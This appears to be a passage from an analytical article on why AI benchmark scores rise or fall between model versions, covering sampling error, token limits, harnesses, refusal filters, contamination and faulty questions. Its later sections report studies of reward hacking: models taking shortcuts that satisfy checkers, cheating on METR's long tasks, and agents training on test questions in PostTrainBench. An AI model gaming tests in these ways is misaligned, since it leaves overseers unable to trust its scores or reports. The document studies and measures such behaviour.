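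The comparison does not isolate the effect of length. Speciale had no agentic training, and DeepSeek gave it extra data and a reward method for mathematical proofs. The proof data probably did little for its programming or science scores, but concentrating on reasoning might have improved all its scores. DeepSeek states that performance improves when it removes the length constraint, and it presents Speciale's results as the evidence. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of the model on the same data and change only the length penalty.

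Token counts are also a poor guide for comparing unrelated models. GPT-5 scored 94.6% on AIME 2025 with 13,000 tokens, a higher score than DeepSeek-V3.2 achieved with 16,000. A drop in token count is a warning sign mainly between versions of the same model.

### An ability that remains but does not show

A model can also score low on a task it is still able to do, which researchers call spurious forgetting. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained on one task and then another. Within 150 steps of training on the second task, accuracy on the first fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Brief retraining on the first task restored accuracy to nearly 100% if it began at any point during those 150 steps, and to 96% if it began at the end of training on the second task. The model could hardly have recovered so fast if it had lost the ability.

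Restoring a lost skill can take little or no retraining, depending on the case. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that 50 to 100 examples, seen one to three times, are often enough. It suggests that the damage mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, which shape the rest. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing the prompt alone restored lost capabilities, and points out that accuracy at a single moment cannot distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge.

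Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter vision model to solve jigsaw puzzles by giving the order of the pieces as a list of numbers, without any reasoning. Its score on RefCOCO, which asks a model to locate an object in a picture, then fell from 88.8% to 6.1%. When asked for an object's position in a set format, the fine-tuned model often replied with a bare list of numbers, as if it were solving a jigsaw. Its score on a yes-or-no test of whether objects were present fell by only one point. This difference suggests that much of the RefCOCO drop came from the form of the answers rather than a loss of visual ability.

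In the same study, the language model's GSM8K score fell from 90.1% to 21.8% after fine-tuning on final answers only. The model probably learned to answer immediately instead of working through the steps. Neglect of mathematics cannot explain the drop, because the training data consisted of mathematics problems. This result makes a similar explanation more plausible for the AIME collapse in *PivotRL*, where the demonstrations came from models that act without long reasoning.

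Training can also change how a model represents text internally. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this as well as test scores, which might not distinguish a lost ability from a mismatch in format. They gave the original and trained models random paragraphs from Wikipedia and checked whether each model treated the same paragraphs as similar. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement with the original, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the fine-tuned model scored 0.56. Fine-tuning had evidently changed more than the style of the answers, although a model can represent text differently and still solve the same problems.

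Researchers can test whether a model has lost an ability by trying to restore it. If a new prompt or more thinking brings back the old score, the model still has the ability. If only retraining helps, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may be relearning the skill. Retraining is most informative when it is very short and the training examples exclude the test questions.

### What happens in larger models

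Larger models also seem to drift. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their chemistry fine-tuning on models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started with better general scores, but high accuracy on chemistry still came with substantial forgetting at every size. They did not repeat the reinforcement-learning runs at the larger sizes, and they say it is unknown how drift relates to forgetting in frontier models.

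Interference between skills may do less harm in larger models. Four of the question-answering benchmarks have scores for three sizes of base model, which have had no post-training. On average across these four, DART's lead over joint training was 9.0 points with 3 billion parameters, 8.4 with 7 billion and 1.7 with 14 billion. The largest model also belongs to a newer family, so size may not explain the smaller lead. Li and colleagues take the result as confirmation that interference persists at larger scale, which is fair, but a 1.7-point gap is much less worrying than a 9-point gap.

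Of the four mechanisms, only shorter reasoning has direct evidence from a large agentic model. DeepSeek trained the standard V3.2 on over 1,800 synthetic environments and about 85,000 agentic tasks, far more than any of the small experiments used. The closest case for hidden abilities is the fall in Claude Opus 4.7's retrieval score. Less thinking may explain that fall, but outsiders cannot retrain the model to check.

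In *PivotRL*, an open 30-billion-parameter model's AIME score collapsed after fine-tuning on terminal commands. Briefly retraining that model on a few dozen solutions it wrote before the fine-tuning, using problems from other competitions, would show how much of its mathematical ability remained.

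## How much of a drop can come from the test rather than the model?

On a 30-question mathematics test, a drop of several points can come entirely from the test, because chance alone moves single-run scores by that much. A different token limit, prompt or harness can move them further. Counting refusals as failures can have an even larger effect, and took almost 38 points off one model's score on a science test.

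### Sampling error

A score varies for two reasons. The model may solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next, and the exam could have contained different problems. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly in a single run, it is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A score of 93% on 30 problems has a standard error of √(0.93 × 0.07 / 30), or about 4.7 points. The difference between two independent scores like this has a standard error √2 times as large, or about 6.6 points. A drop of one question, or 3.3 points, is well within one standard error.

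When both versions have answered the same problems once, a sign test is more exact. It leaves out the problems on which the versions agree and gives the probability that coin tosses would split the rest at least as unevenly in either direction. If the new version fails five problems that the old one solved and gains none, that probability is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.3%. With six problems it is 3.1%, so six problems, or 20 points, is the smallest drop that is significant at the usual 5% level. If the new version also gains one problem, it has to lose eight for the drop to be significant.

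Evaluators often average many runs to reduce the noise, but this only removes part of it. With k runs per question, the squared standard error is

(B + W / k) / n

where B is the variance in success rates between questions and W is the average variance between runs on the same question. More runs shrink only the second term. Suppose a model always solves 26 of the 30 problems and solves each of the other four half the time, for an average of 93.3%. In a single run, the model's inconsistency contributes 3.3 points of standard error and the choice of problems 3.1, which combine to 4.6. After 32 runs, the inconsistency contributes only 0.6 points, but the total is still 3.2.

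Published error bars may cover only the variation between runs. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo et al., 2026) describes a one-billion-parameter mathematics model from the company Paradigma that scores 90.2% on AIME 2025, with a standard error of 0.49 points calculated from the spread of 32 runs. By the formulas above, the choice of problems contributes a standard error of about 4.7 points. This larger error matters when using the score to estimate how good the model is at competition mathematics in general, but not when measuring how it does on these 30 problems.

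Comparing two versions problem by problem removes much of the error, because a hard problem tends to be hard for both. The paired standard error is the standard deviation of the per-problem differences in success rate, divided by the square root of the number of problems. Suppose a new version of the model in the example drops from 100% to 80% on six problems and stays the same on the rest, which lowers its average by four points. After 32 runs of each version, the paired standard error is about 1.8 points, so the drop is probably real. Treating the two averages as independent gives a standard error of 4.5 points, which makes the same drop look like noise.

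The opposite mistake is to count related answers as independent. Thirty-two attempts at each of 30 problems make 960 answers, and using n = 960 in the first formula gives a standard error of only 0.8 points for the original model, a quarter of the correct figure. A clustered standard error avoids this by grouping related answers, here all attempts at the same problem. It adds up each group's deviations from the overall average, squares these totals, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of answers. Agentic tests may also need clustering, because several tasks in SWE-bench Pro can come from the same code base.

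### Token limits

An answer cut off by a token limit scores zero, so the choice of limit can reverse a comparison. Prignano and colleagues tested the same training stages at two context limits, 65,536 and 131,072 tokens, and some gains at one limit were losses at the other. The table shows the effect of their first round of reinforcement learning, which came directly after a stage in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

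| Benchmark | Shorter limit: before → after (%) | Longer limit: before → after (%) | Mean tokens per answer at the longer limit: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 80.5 → 85.6 | 87.3 → 85.4 | 35,506 → 22,736 |
| AIME 2026 | 83.5 → 87.5 | 91.3 → 88.5 | 32,800 → 19,502 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 76.2 → 80.7 | 81.8 → 82.0 | 42,709 → 26,973 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 62.4 → 73.0 | 74.2 → 72.2 | 44,842 → 28,404 |
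| MathArena's Apex Shortlist | 21.8 → 33.4 | 34.5 → 35.2 | 59,860 → 38,747 |
| BeyondAIME | 52.3 → 65.3 | 66.0 → 66.0 | 49,517 → 30,540 |
| ArXivMath May 2026 | 15.4 → 25.1 | 24.7 → 26.1 | 65,128 → 34,097 |

On AIME 2025, this round of training appears to raise the score by 5.10 points at the shorter limit and lower it by 1.87 points at the longer one. Averaged over all seven tests, the score rises by 8.4 points at the shorter limit and falls by 0.6 at the longer one.

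The explanation is in the last column. Most of the apparent gain in mathematics came from finishing more answers within the shorter limit. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote over 35,000 tokens on an average AIME 2025 problem, so some of its answers must have run past that limit. Doubling the limit raised its score by 6.8 points. After reinforcement learning, its answers were about a third shorter, and doubling the limit made almost no difference. Training had capped answers at 61,440 tokens, partly to encourage concise reasoning, so it rewarded the model for finishing in time.

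The 1.87-point loss is less certain. Models with similar scores in the same report have run-to-run standard errors of about 0.8 points, which implies a standard error of about 1.1 points for the difference between two scores. Chance could therefore produce a loss of this size. Prignano and colleagues also ran different numbers of simultaneous requests at the two limits and didn't measure the effect.

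After a second round of reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on solutions of up to 131,000 tokens, and it began to write longer answers. Its AIME 2025 score rose by 1.77 points at the longer limit but fell by about 0.31 at the shorter one. The team estimated the second figure by cutting off the long answers. Both changes are small, but if a new version writes longer answers than its predecessor, an evaluator who keeps the old limit may record an improvement as a loss.

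Limite is a very small model and uses far more tokens than most. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 16,000 tokens on AIME 2025, so a 64,000-token limit would rarely have cut off its answers. But its reasoning-only version, Speciale, averaged 77,000 on Codeforces programming problems, where the same limit would have cut off many. Limite's training was purely mathematical, so its results are evidence about token limits and not about agentic training.

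### Reasoning effort, tools and prompts

A model can also stop early because of its effort setting. Less thinking is the leading explanation for Claude Opus 4.7's lower long-context scores. Publishing only the best result across settings can overstate a model's score. According to Forlini's 2026 Fortune report, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra describes its scores as "the maximum at any effort". Suppose a model is equally good at three settings, and each single-run score has the 3.3 points of run-to-run error from the example above. The highest of the three scores will be about 2.8 points too high on average. If the developer tests an equally good next version at only one setting, it will seem to have dropped by about 2.8 points.

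Tools make a larger difference. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored nearly ten points higher on AIME 2025 with Python. FrontierMath gives every model Python, under rules listed in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Each piece of code may run for up to 30 seconds, and nothing it stores is kept for the next call. The model must submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens, and the conversation ends at a million. Both limits count input and output tokens. Epoch AI warns the model in the prompt that its variables will not be kept. A version trained in a terminal that keeps variables between calls might still waste calls by relying on them, and its score could drop for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

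The prompt can matter as much. Prignano and colleagues trained three copies of their base model a little further and averaged the parameters. Without thinking, the averaged model scored 63.5% on GSM8K's school word problems, 17 points below the base model. With thinking, it scored 81.5% on the harder MATH-500, up from 73.4%, and 34.1% on AIME 2026, up from 16.9%. A model that had become worse at arithmetic would be unlikely to improve on these harder tests. The team suspects that the GSM8K score fell because the worked examples in the prompt imitated MATH problems and suited GSM8K badly. The averaged model may have been more sensitive to this mismatch than the base model.

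Grading can also distort scores. On ArXivMath, a set of problems from recent research papers, Prignano and colleagues found that MathArena's published grader accepted some wrong answers and rejected some right ones, so they used a different grader. They also scored each response under three rules, ranging from one that accepts only a properly formatted final answer to one that accepts the right value anywhere in the response. A drop that appears only under the strictest rule suggests a change in format.

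### The harness

On agentic tests, changing the harness can affect the score more than changing the model version. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a model learns to solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, used its own harness and measured 62.7% for the same model, 37 points lower (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the harness behind the higher score as proprietary software that rival developers cannot use.

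Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, notes that a harness also controls how the agent shortens its history when the context fills up and what happens after a failed call. He cites researchers who raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points by changing only the harness. That model is old, but the benchmark tables in current model launches contain differences just as large. Anthropic reports 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench, while Meta reports 50.3% for the same model. On OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic's figure is the higher one, at 75.4% to Meta's 68.3%.

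Marie also shows that these tables mix results from several sources. For example, Google's table for Gemini 3.8 Flash takes Opus 5's OSWorld score from Anthropic's announcement. Reusing a published score is fine if the conditions match, but a reader who took Opus 5's AutomationBench score from Meta and the score of Opus 5's successor from Anthropic could see a drop of 20 points or more caused only by the change of evaluator.

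### Scores near the ceiling

A model near the maximum score, such as GLM-5 on HMMT November, has little room to improve. Luck may also have raised its score, especially if the score is a record. An equally good successor would then probably score lower.

Large differences in ability also shrink to a few points near a benchmark's ceiling. Prignano and colleagues list Limite at 94.0% on AIME 2026 and GLM-5.2, a model with over 700 times as many parameters, at 99.2%. On ArXivMath, which is far from saturated, the scores are 25.1% and 56.7%. Limite even beats the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro by 2.3 points on AIME 2026, where a single question can put the less capable of two high-scoring models ahead, but trails it by almost 16 points on the Apex Shortlist. Some of the larger models' scores come from other evaluators, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of this size.

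Evaluators replace saturated tests, which can itself lower combined scores. *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, from the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, reports that Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index twice within about a week of Astra's release. The first revision removed GPQA Diamond, which was saturated, and added new tests. The second added Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench. Astra's score fell from 61 to 55 to 53, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 66 to 57 to 53, so the revisions erased Fable 5.1's lead.

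### Faulty questions

FrontierMath shows how many errors a carefully made test can contain. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked its problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports 350 of them, with 300 in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4, the hardest. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released a corrected version in June. It had repaired 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1–3, and repaired 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. These changes affected 147 problems, or 42% of the original test.

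All models scored higher on the corrected problems, and their ranking stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The faults had therefore mostly kept correct answers from being counted, and had affected the models fairly evenly. This supports comparing models within one edition of the test, but comparisons across editions are unsafe because an old model's score on the corrected problems could easily exceed a new model's score on the faulty ones.

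A wrong answer key can also penalize improvement. If an older model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the problem, it gets the point, and a newer model that avoids the mistake loses it. This could matter a lot when scores are close to the maximum, because the few remaining "errors" may be problems where the model is right and the key is wrong.

### Answers the older model had seen

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. If the older version had memorized some answers and the newer one had not, the newer one could score lower without being worse at math. MathArena found eight of the AIME 2025 problems online in similar form. Suppose a model would solve nine out of ten such problems unaided. Memorizing all eight would then add 0.8 of a problem, or 2.7 points, to its expected score, which is about the size of the drops in some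 release tables. A weaker model could gain much more.

Contamination is hard to check from outside, but FrontierMath allows a partial test because OpenAI, which funded it, has the solutions to only some of the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's results on those problems with its results on the rest. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI could see every problem, but Epoch AI held back some of the solutions. The model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others, which is the direction contamination would produce. In Tier 4, Epoch AI held back some of the problems as well, and the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. The Tier 4 sets had only 28 and 20 problems, so even a gap of 30 points could be chance.

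A model can also find published work during the test that makes a problem easier. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. A successor tested without access to that preprint might fail the problem even if it is better at math.

### Refusals and server faults

Claude Fable 5 is the clearest case of safeguards changing a score. Anthropic's filters screened every prompt for content about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI model engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts instead. Through the API, which most evaluators used, a flagged prompt got no answer unless the evaluator chose to have Opus 4.8 retry it.

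*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports results from several independent evaluators, including Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks. On GPQA Diamond, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.2% with Opus 4.8's answers included and 55.6% with refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. The same change in scoring lowered Fable 5's result on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.1% to 74.9%, because few of the index's questions touched the filtered subjects.

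Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' index. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long agentic tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35%, sometimes handing over to Opus 4.8 halfway through. The handover appeared only in a separate log, so an evaluator who read just the answers could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over.

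These filters probably have little effect on competition mathematics scores, since AIME problems are unrelated to the subjects they screen for. They are more likely to lower scores on science and agentic tests. Anthropic can also retune the filters at any time, so the same model may score differently a month later.

Faults in the servers that run a model can also lower its score. If 3% of requests time out and the harness marks them wrong, a model that would have scored 93% gets 90.2%. A harness may instead retry failed requests or leave them out of the score. A published score usually doesn't show how many requests failed.

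### The changing scores of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, shows that reported scores can change within a day or so. Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that OpenAI had posted it shortly after 2 p.m. New York time, withdrawn it, and republished it with different numbers.

| Measure | Model | First version (%) | Republished version, 3 September (%) | Evening of 4 September (%) |
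|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83 | 80.5 | 83 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | 78 | 83 |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| ExploitBench, OpenAI's internal version | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

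OpenAI told Forlini that the higher ExploitBench score came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy, and that it might restore the lower score. A spokesperson explained the other changes more generally, saying that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact checkpoint (saved version of the model), the harness and the run.

Outside experts disagreed about how innocent these changes were. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford noted that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions and that better numbers help their marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, was not surprised, because settings often change in the days before a launch. The changes did not all favour OpenAI, since two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a healthcare test. Most of the mathematics and hallucination changes were later reversed, wholly or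 in part. This pattern fits hasty corrections at least as well as a plan to make Astra look better.

In the mathematics scores, such changes come from only a few problems. FrontierMath Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, and every percentage in those rows matches a whole number of correct answers out of the other 41. Fable 5.1's score on OpenAI's page went from 36 correct answers to 32 and then to 34. Its predecessor, Fable 5, scored 87.8%, or 36 correct answers. Anthropic's new version therefore appeared level with the old one at first, then four problems worse, then two. Even a loss of four is below the six that a sign test requires for significance.

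## Are the agentic gains real, or have models learned to game the tests?

Most agentic gains seem to be real, but they are smaller on unfamiliar tasks than on tasks similar to those used in training. In the best-documented experiment, about a third of the gain carried over to outside tests. Gaming probably has little effect on most scores that have been carefully checked, but it can prevent evaluators from getting a reliable score on the longest and hardest tasks.

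### How agentic training rewards gaming

In agentic training, the model can read and change much of what the checking program inspects, such as files or a database. A shortcut that satisfies the checker earns the same reward as doing the task properly, so training makes the shortcut more likely.

Shortcuts become more common fastest on hard tasks, where honest attempts rarely pass. Suppose a model tries a shortcut in 10 out of 100 attempts at a task, and the shortcut always passes. If 90% of the honest attempts pass, there are 81 honest solutions, and shortcuts make up 11% of the successes that training reinforces. If only 10% of the honest attempts pass, there are nine honest solutions, and shortcuts make up 53%.

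Developers trying to help a weak model learn can also introduce rewards that the model can game. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues describe a case in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026). They trained an open model at Surge AI, which sells training data and environments, and at first rewarded partial stretches of each attempt. The model learned to produce stretches that scored well instead of finishing the task, so the team dropped this reward.

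The final reward was the share of the task's criteria that the model met, but it still rewarded activity when that share was below half. An attempt could earn 0.30 for making six tool calls, 0.05 for using more than three different tools and 0.05 for ending normally. An attempt that met none of the criteria could therefore earn 0.40, as much as one that met 40% of them. This helped the model get started on tasks it almost never solved, but it also rewarded tool calls that did nothing to complete the task.

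### Separating skill from test-specific gain

A benchmark score can be written as

score = intended skill + test-specific gain

The intended skill is what the test's designer wanted to measure. The test-specific gain is the part of a score change that doesn't carry over to similar work elsewhere. It can come from gaming, memorized answers, or familiarity with the test's tools or answer format. It can also be negative, for example when a model knows the answer but presents it in a form the grader rejects.

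The invented numbers below show how a new model version can look better at long tasks and worse at mathematics even though its skills have not changed.

| Invented example | Intended skill | Test-specific gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks, old version | 50 | 2 | 52 |
| Long tasks, new version | 50 | 12 | 62 |
| Mathematics, old version | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| Mathematics, new version | 88 | 1 | 89 |

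The new version scores ten points higher on the long tasks because it has learned shortcuts that satisfy the checker. It scores four points lower in mathematics because the old version remembered a few answers that the new one does not. Both changes are artefacts, but readers cannot tell this from the scores alone.

Grading a model's programs with a second, stricter evaluator can reveal part of the test-specific gain. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) does this with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. During training on programming problems, a lenient evaluator, which programs can fool, sets the reward. A strict evaluator grades the same programs but does not affect the training. If 60% of a model's programs passed the lenient evaluator and 45% passed the strict one, gaming would account for 15 points of the lenient score.

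A strict grader catches only the shortcuts its designer thought of. It also can't detect overspecialization, in which a model solves the tasks it trained on without shortcuts but has learned little that helps elsewhere. To detect that, evaluators have to test the model on different tasks.

### How often models game tests

Rates of gaming differ widely between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as skipping a required check or taking the answer from a file the model could access. How often models took a shortcut ranged from 0% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

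DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and pre-training, took shortcuts on only 0.6% of tasks. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, whereas V3's post-training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. The study's design implies 180 tasks per model, so R1-Zero took 25 shortcuts and V3 took one. The difference is far too large to be chance, but Thaman acknowledges that the two models' post-training also differed in ways other than the use of reinforcement learning.

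Studies that train their own models give stronger evidence about the cause. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small models on number puzzles in which they could pass the tests without solving the puzzle, then tested them on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the rate of gaming rose from 4% before training to 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. Gaming learned on one kind of task can therefore inflate scores on another, including a narrow benchmark.

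*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) extends this to agentic training over many steps. It trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on coding tasks with exploitable tests, then measured gaming on held-out tasks. The tests in those held-out tasks contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by gaming or by treating the tests as special cases. Some of the models had earlier training meant to give them a good character, but it did not prevent the gaming.

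These experiments deliberately used tasks that models could exploit, so their rates of gaming don't apply to released models, whose developers try to remove such tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that gaming declined over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, but could not rule out that it had only moved to harder tasks. Thaman's results make this a serious possibility, because models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

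Scores on visible tests can exaggerate a coding agent's skill even when the agent isn't gaming them. *SpecBench* (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with some tests they could see and others they could not. High scores on the visible tests often greatly overstated how well the finished program met its specification, especially on longer tasks. Some agents had deliberately exploited the visible tests, but more often they had built features that worked separately and failed together.

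### When gaming changes the score

Gaming affects a score most when the model could not have solved the task honestly. The clearest example is the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI models. METR gives models over a hundred software tasks and estimates how long skilled people need for each one. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's time horizon is the time at which the predicted chance is 50%.

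METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Its estimate of Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how it scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
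| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The first rule assumes that Sol would have failed every task on which it cheated, and the last assumes that it would have solved them all. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids both assumptions, but it removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. With so few failures left among the long tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% far beyond the range METR can measure well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

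METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond existing models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI shared. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Sol would be far ahead of both under the most lenient rule. METR says the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

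On BrowseComp, by contrast, corrections for unintended solutions barely changed the scores. Anthropic ran an improved cheating check on Claude Opus 4.6's results and found three answers that its first check had missed. Marking them wrong lowered the score by 0.24 points, from 83.97% to 83.73%. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same correction for that model involved nine answers and lowered its score from 74.72% to 74.01%. These figures cover only what the first check missed, not the total amount of gaming, but they suggest that the errors remaining after a developer has screened the results are small. The BrowseComp score fell 4.4 points between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which is 18 times the correction for Opus 4.6.

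Anthropic also reran the flagged questions with the leaked material blocked. The improved check had flagged 11 answers from several copies of Opus 4.6 working together, and the model got eight of those questions right on the rerun. Sonnet 4.6 got five out of 11 right. Marking every flagged answer wrong would therefore have underestimated both models.

Thaman's results are similar. Removing the shortcuts from the environment cut their use by 87.7% without lowering the success rate. In these cases, shortcuts mostly saved effort. METR's longest tasks are probably different, because Sol may have had no honest way to solve them.

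### What happens when agents train for one benchmark

Agents can also game a benchmark by putting its questions into another model's training data. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to improve a small base model's score on a single benchmark in ten hours, using one processor. It used four base models and seven benchmarks, including AIME 2025, HumanEval and the function-calling test BFCL. The rules prohibited training on the test data and submitting a different model. A language model checked each run, and those that broke the rules received the untrained model's score.

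In an extended round of tests, this check flagged contamination 23 times across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 flags in 84 runs. Eight of those flags were for HumanEval, which accounted for 12 of its runs, so the check may have flagged up to two-thirds of its HumanEval runs. Some agents loaded the test questions directly, and others wrote training examples that closely copied them.

Some of this was unintentional. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on BFCL's test questions, which the public dataset labels as a "train" subset, and often failed to identify them as the test. Human developers could easily make the same mistake, and training on the test questions inflates the score whether or not it is deliberate.

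Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, since Opus 4.6 had both the highest average score and the most flags. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, only 1.6 points behind, with no flags, so capability evidently doesn't determine how often an agent breaks the rules.

Some of the gain in legitimate runs may also be specific to the test. Opus 4.6's training raised the models' weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, but putting a few worked examples in the prompt, with no training, raised it to 18.1%. Examples alone could therefore achieve about two-thirds of the improvement, probably in large part by showing the models how to format their answers.

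The gains also varied widely between benchmarks. Opus 4.6 raised the average BFCL score from 1.5% to 75.9%, but the average AIME score only from 1.7% to 5.0%, a gain of one question out of 30. Another agent trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's own post-trained version. Google trained its version for general use, while the agent optimized only for function calling. A high score on one agentic benchmark can therefore come from legitimate but very narrow training.

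### Do the gains carry over to other tests?

Testing a model on unfamiliar tasks is the best way to find out how much of its gain is specific to the training. Developers often hold out some of their own tasks for this, but these share the training tasks' tools, templates and grading style. Surge AI points out that a model that has learned to exploit these shared features will also do well on the held-out tasks.

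Mehta and colleagues therefore also tested their model on outside benchmarks. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 long tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsers, first with supervised fine-tuning on another model's successful attempts and then with reinforcement learning. This appears to be the same experiment as in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence.

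The table gives the scores before and after training. The last column shows the share of the original failures that training eliminated, which makes tests with different starting scores easier to compare.

| Test | Before → after (%) | Gain (points) | Failures eliminated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI's holdout | 10.0 → 27.5 | 17.5 | 19 |
| Toolathlon | 22.2 → 31.8 | 9.6 | 12 |
| τ²-Bench | 54.8 → 60.1 | 5.3 | 12 |
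| BFCL-V4 | 55.7 → 59.2 | 3.5 | 8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5 → 26.3 | 5.8 | 7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9 → 47.7 | 2.8 | 5 |

Surge AI's blog post reports a holdout gain of 17.3 points, almost the same as the paper's 17.5. The average gain on the five outside tests is 5.4 points, or 31% of the holdout gain. The outside improvement is just under half the holdout improvement when measured by failures eliminated, and about a fifth when measured in log-odds. How much of the gain carries over depends considerably on the scale, but scores improved on every test.

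Toolathlon shows the largest gain of the five outside benchmarks, but it is also the least independent. The training reused some of its tools, and its results influenced the choice of both the starting model and the model that provided the demonstrations. The average gain on the other four is 4.4 points, a quarter of the holdout gain.

The holdout figure is uncertain too. With only 40 tasks, a gain of 17.5 points means seven more successes, and its standard error is at least six points. Mehta and colleagues ran the full training only once and do not claim statistical significance. They also found that repeating the same 363 tasks a second and third time eventually made the model worse, which suggests it had begun to overfit.

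The SWE-Bench Pro result is the best evidence of real skill, because the training contained no software engineering. After training, the model ran formal tests in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%, and added an average of 112 lines of code per task, down from 416. The training did not reward either change, but it did directly reward using tools and finishing normally. That may explain part of the gain on Toolathlon's office tasks, where the original model had completed none.

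Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that its training tasks have wide benefits. Its earlier paper, *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), also reports outside gains, including 7.4% on the retail part of τ²-Bench, but it comes from the same company. Studies of other training data provide some independent support:

- *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to use travel-booking tools. Its score on BFCL's web-search tasks rose from 3.5% to 10.5%, and on the memory tasks from 17.4% to 21.7%, when the model used its built-in function calling. The overall BFCL score rose by only 1.8 points, because the other categories hardly changed.
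- *From Failure to Mastery* (2026) reports a larger rise, from 6.9% to 20.4%, for an 8-billion-parameter model on the same two kinds of BFCL task, which it had kept out of training.
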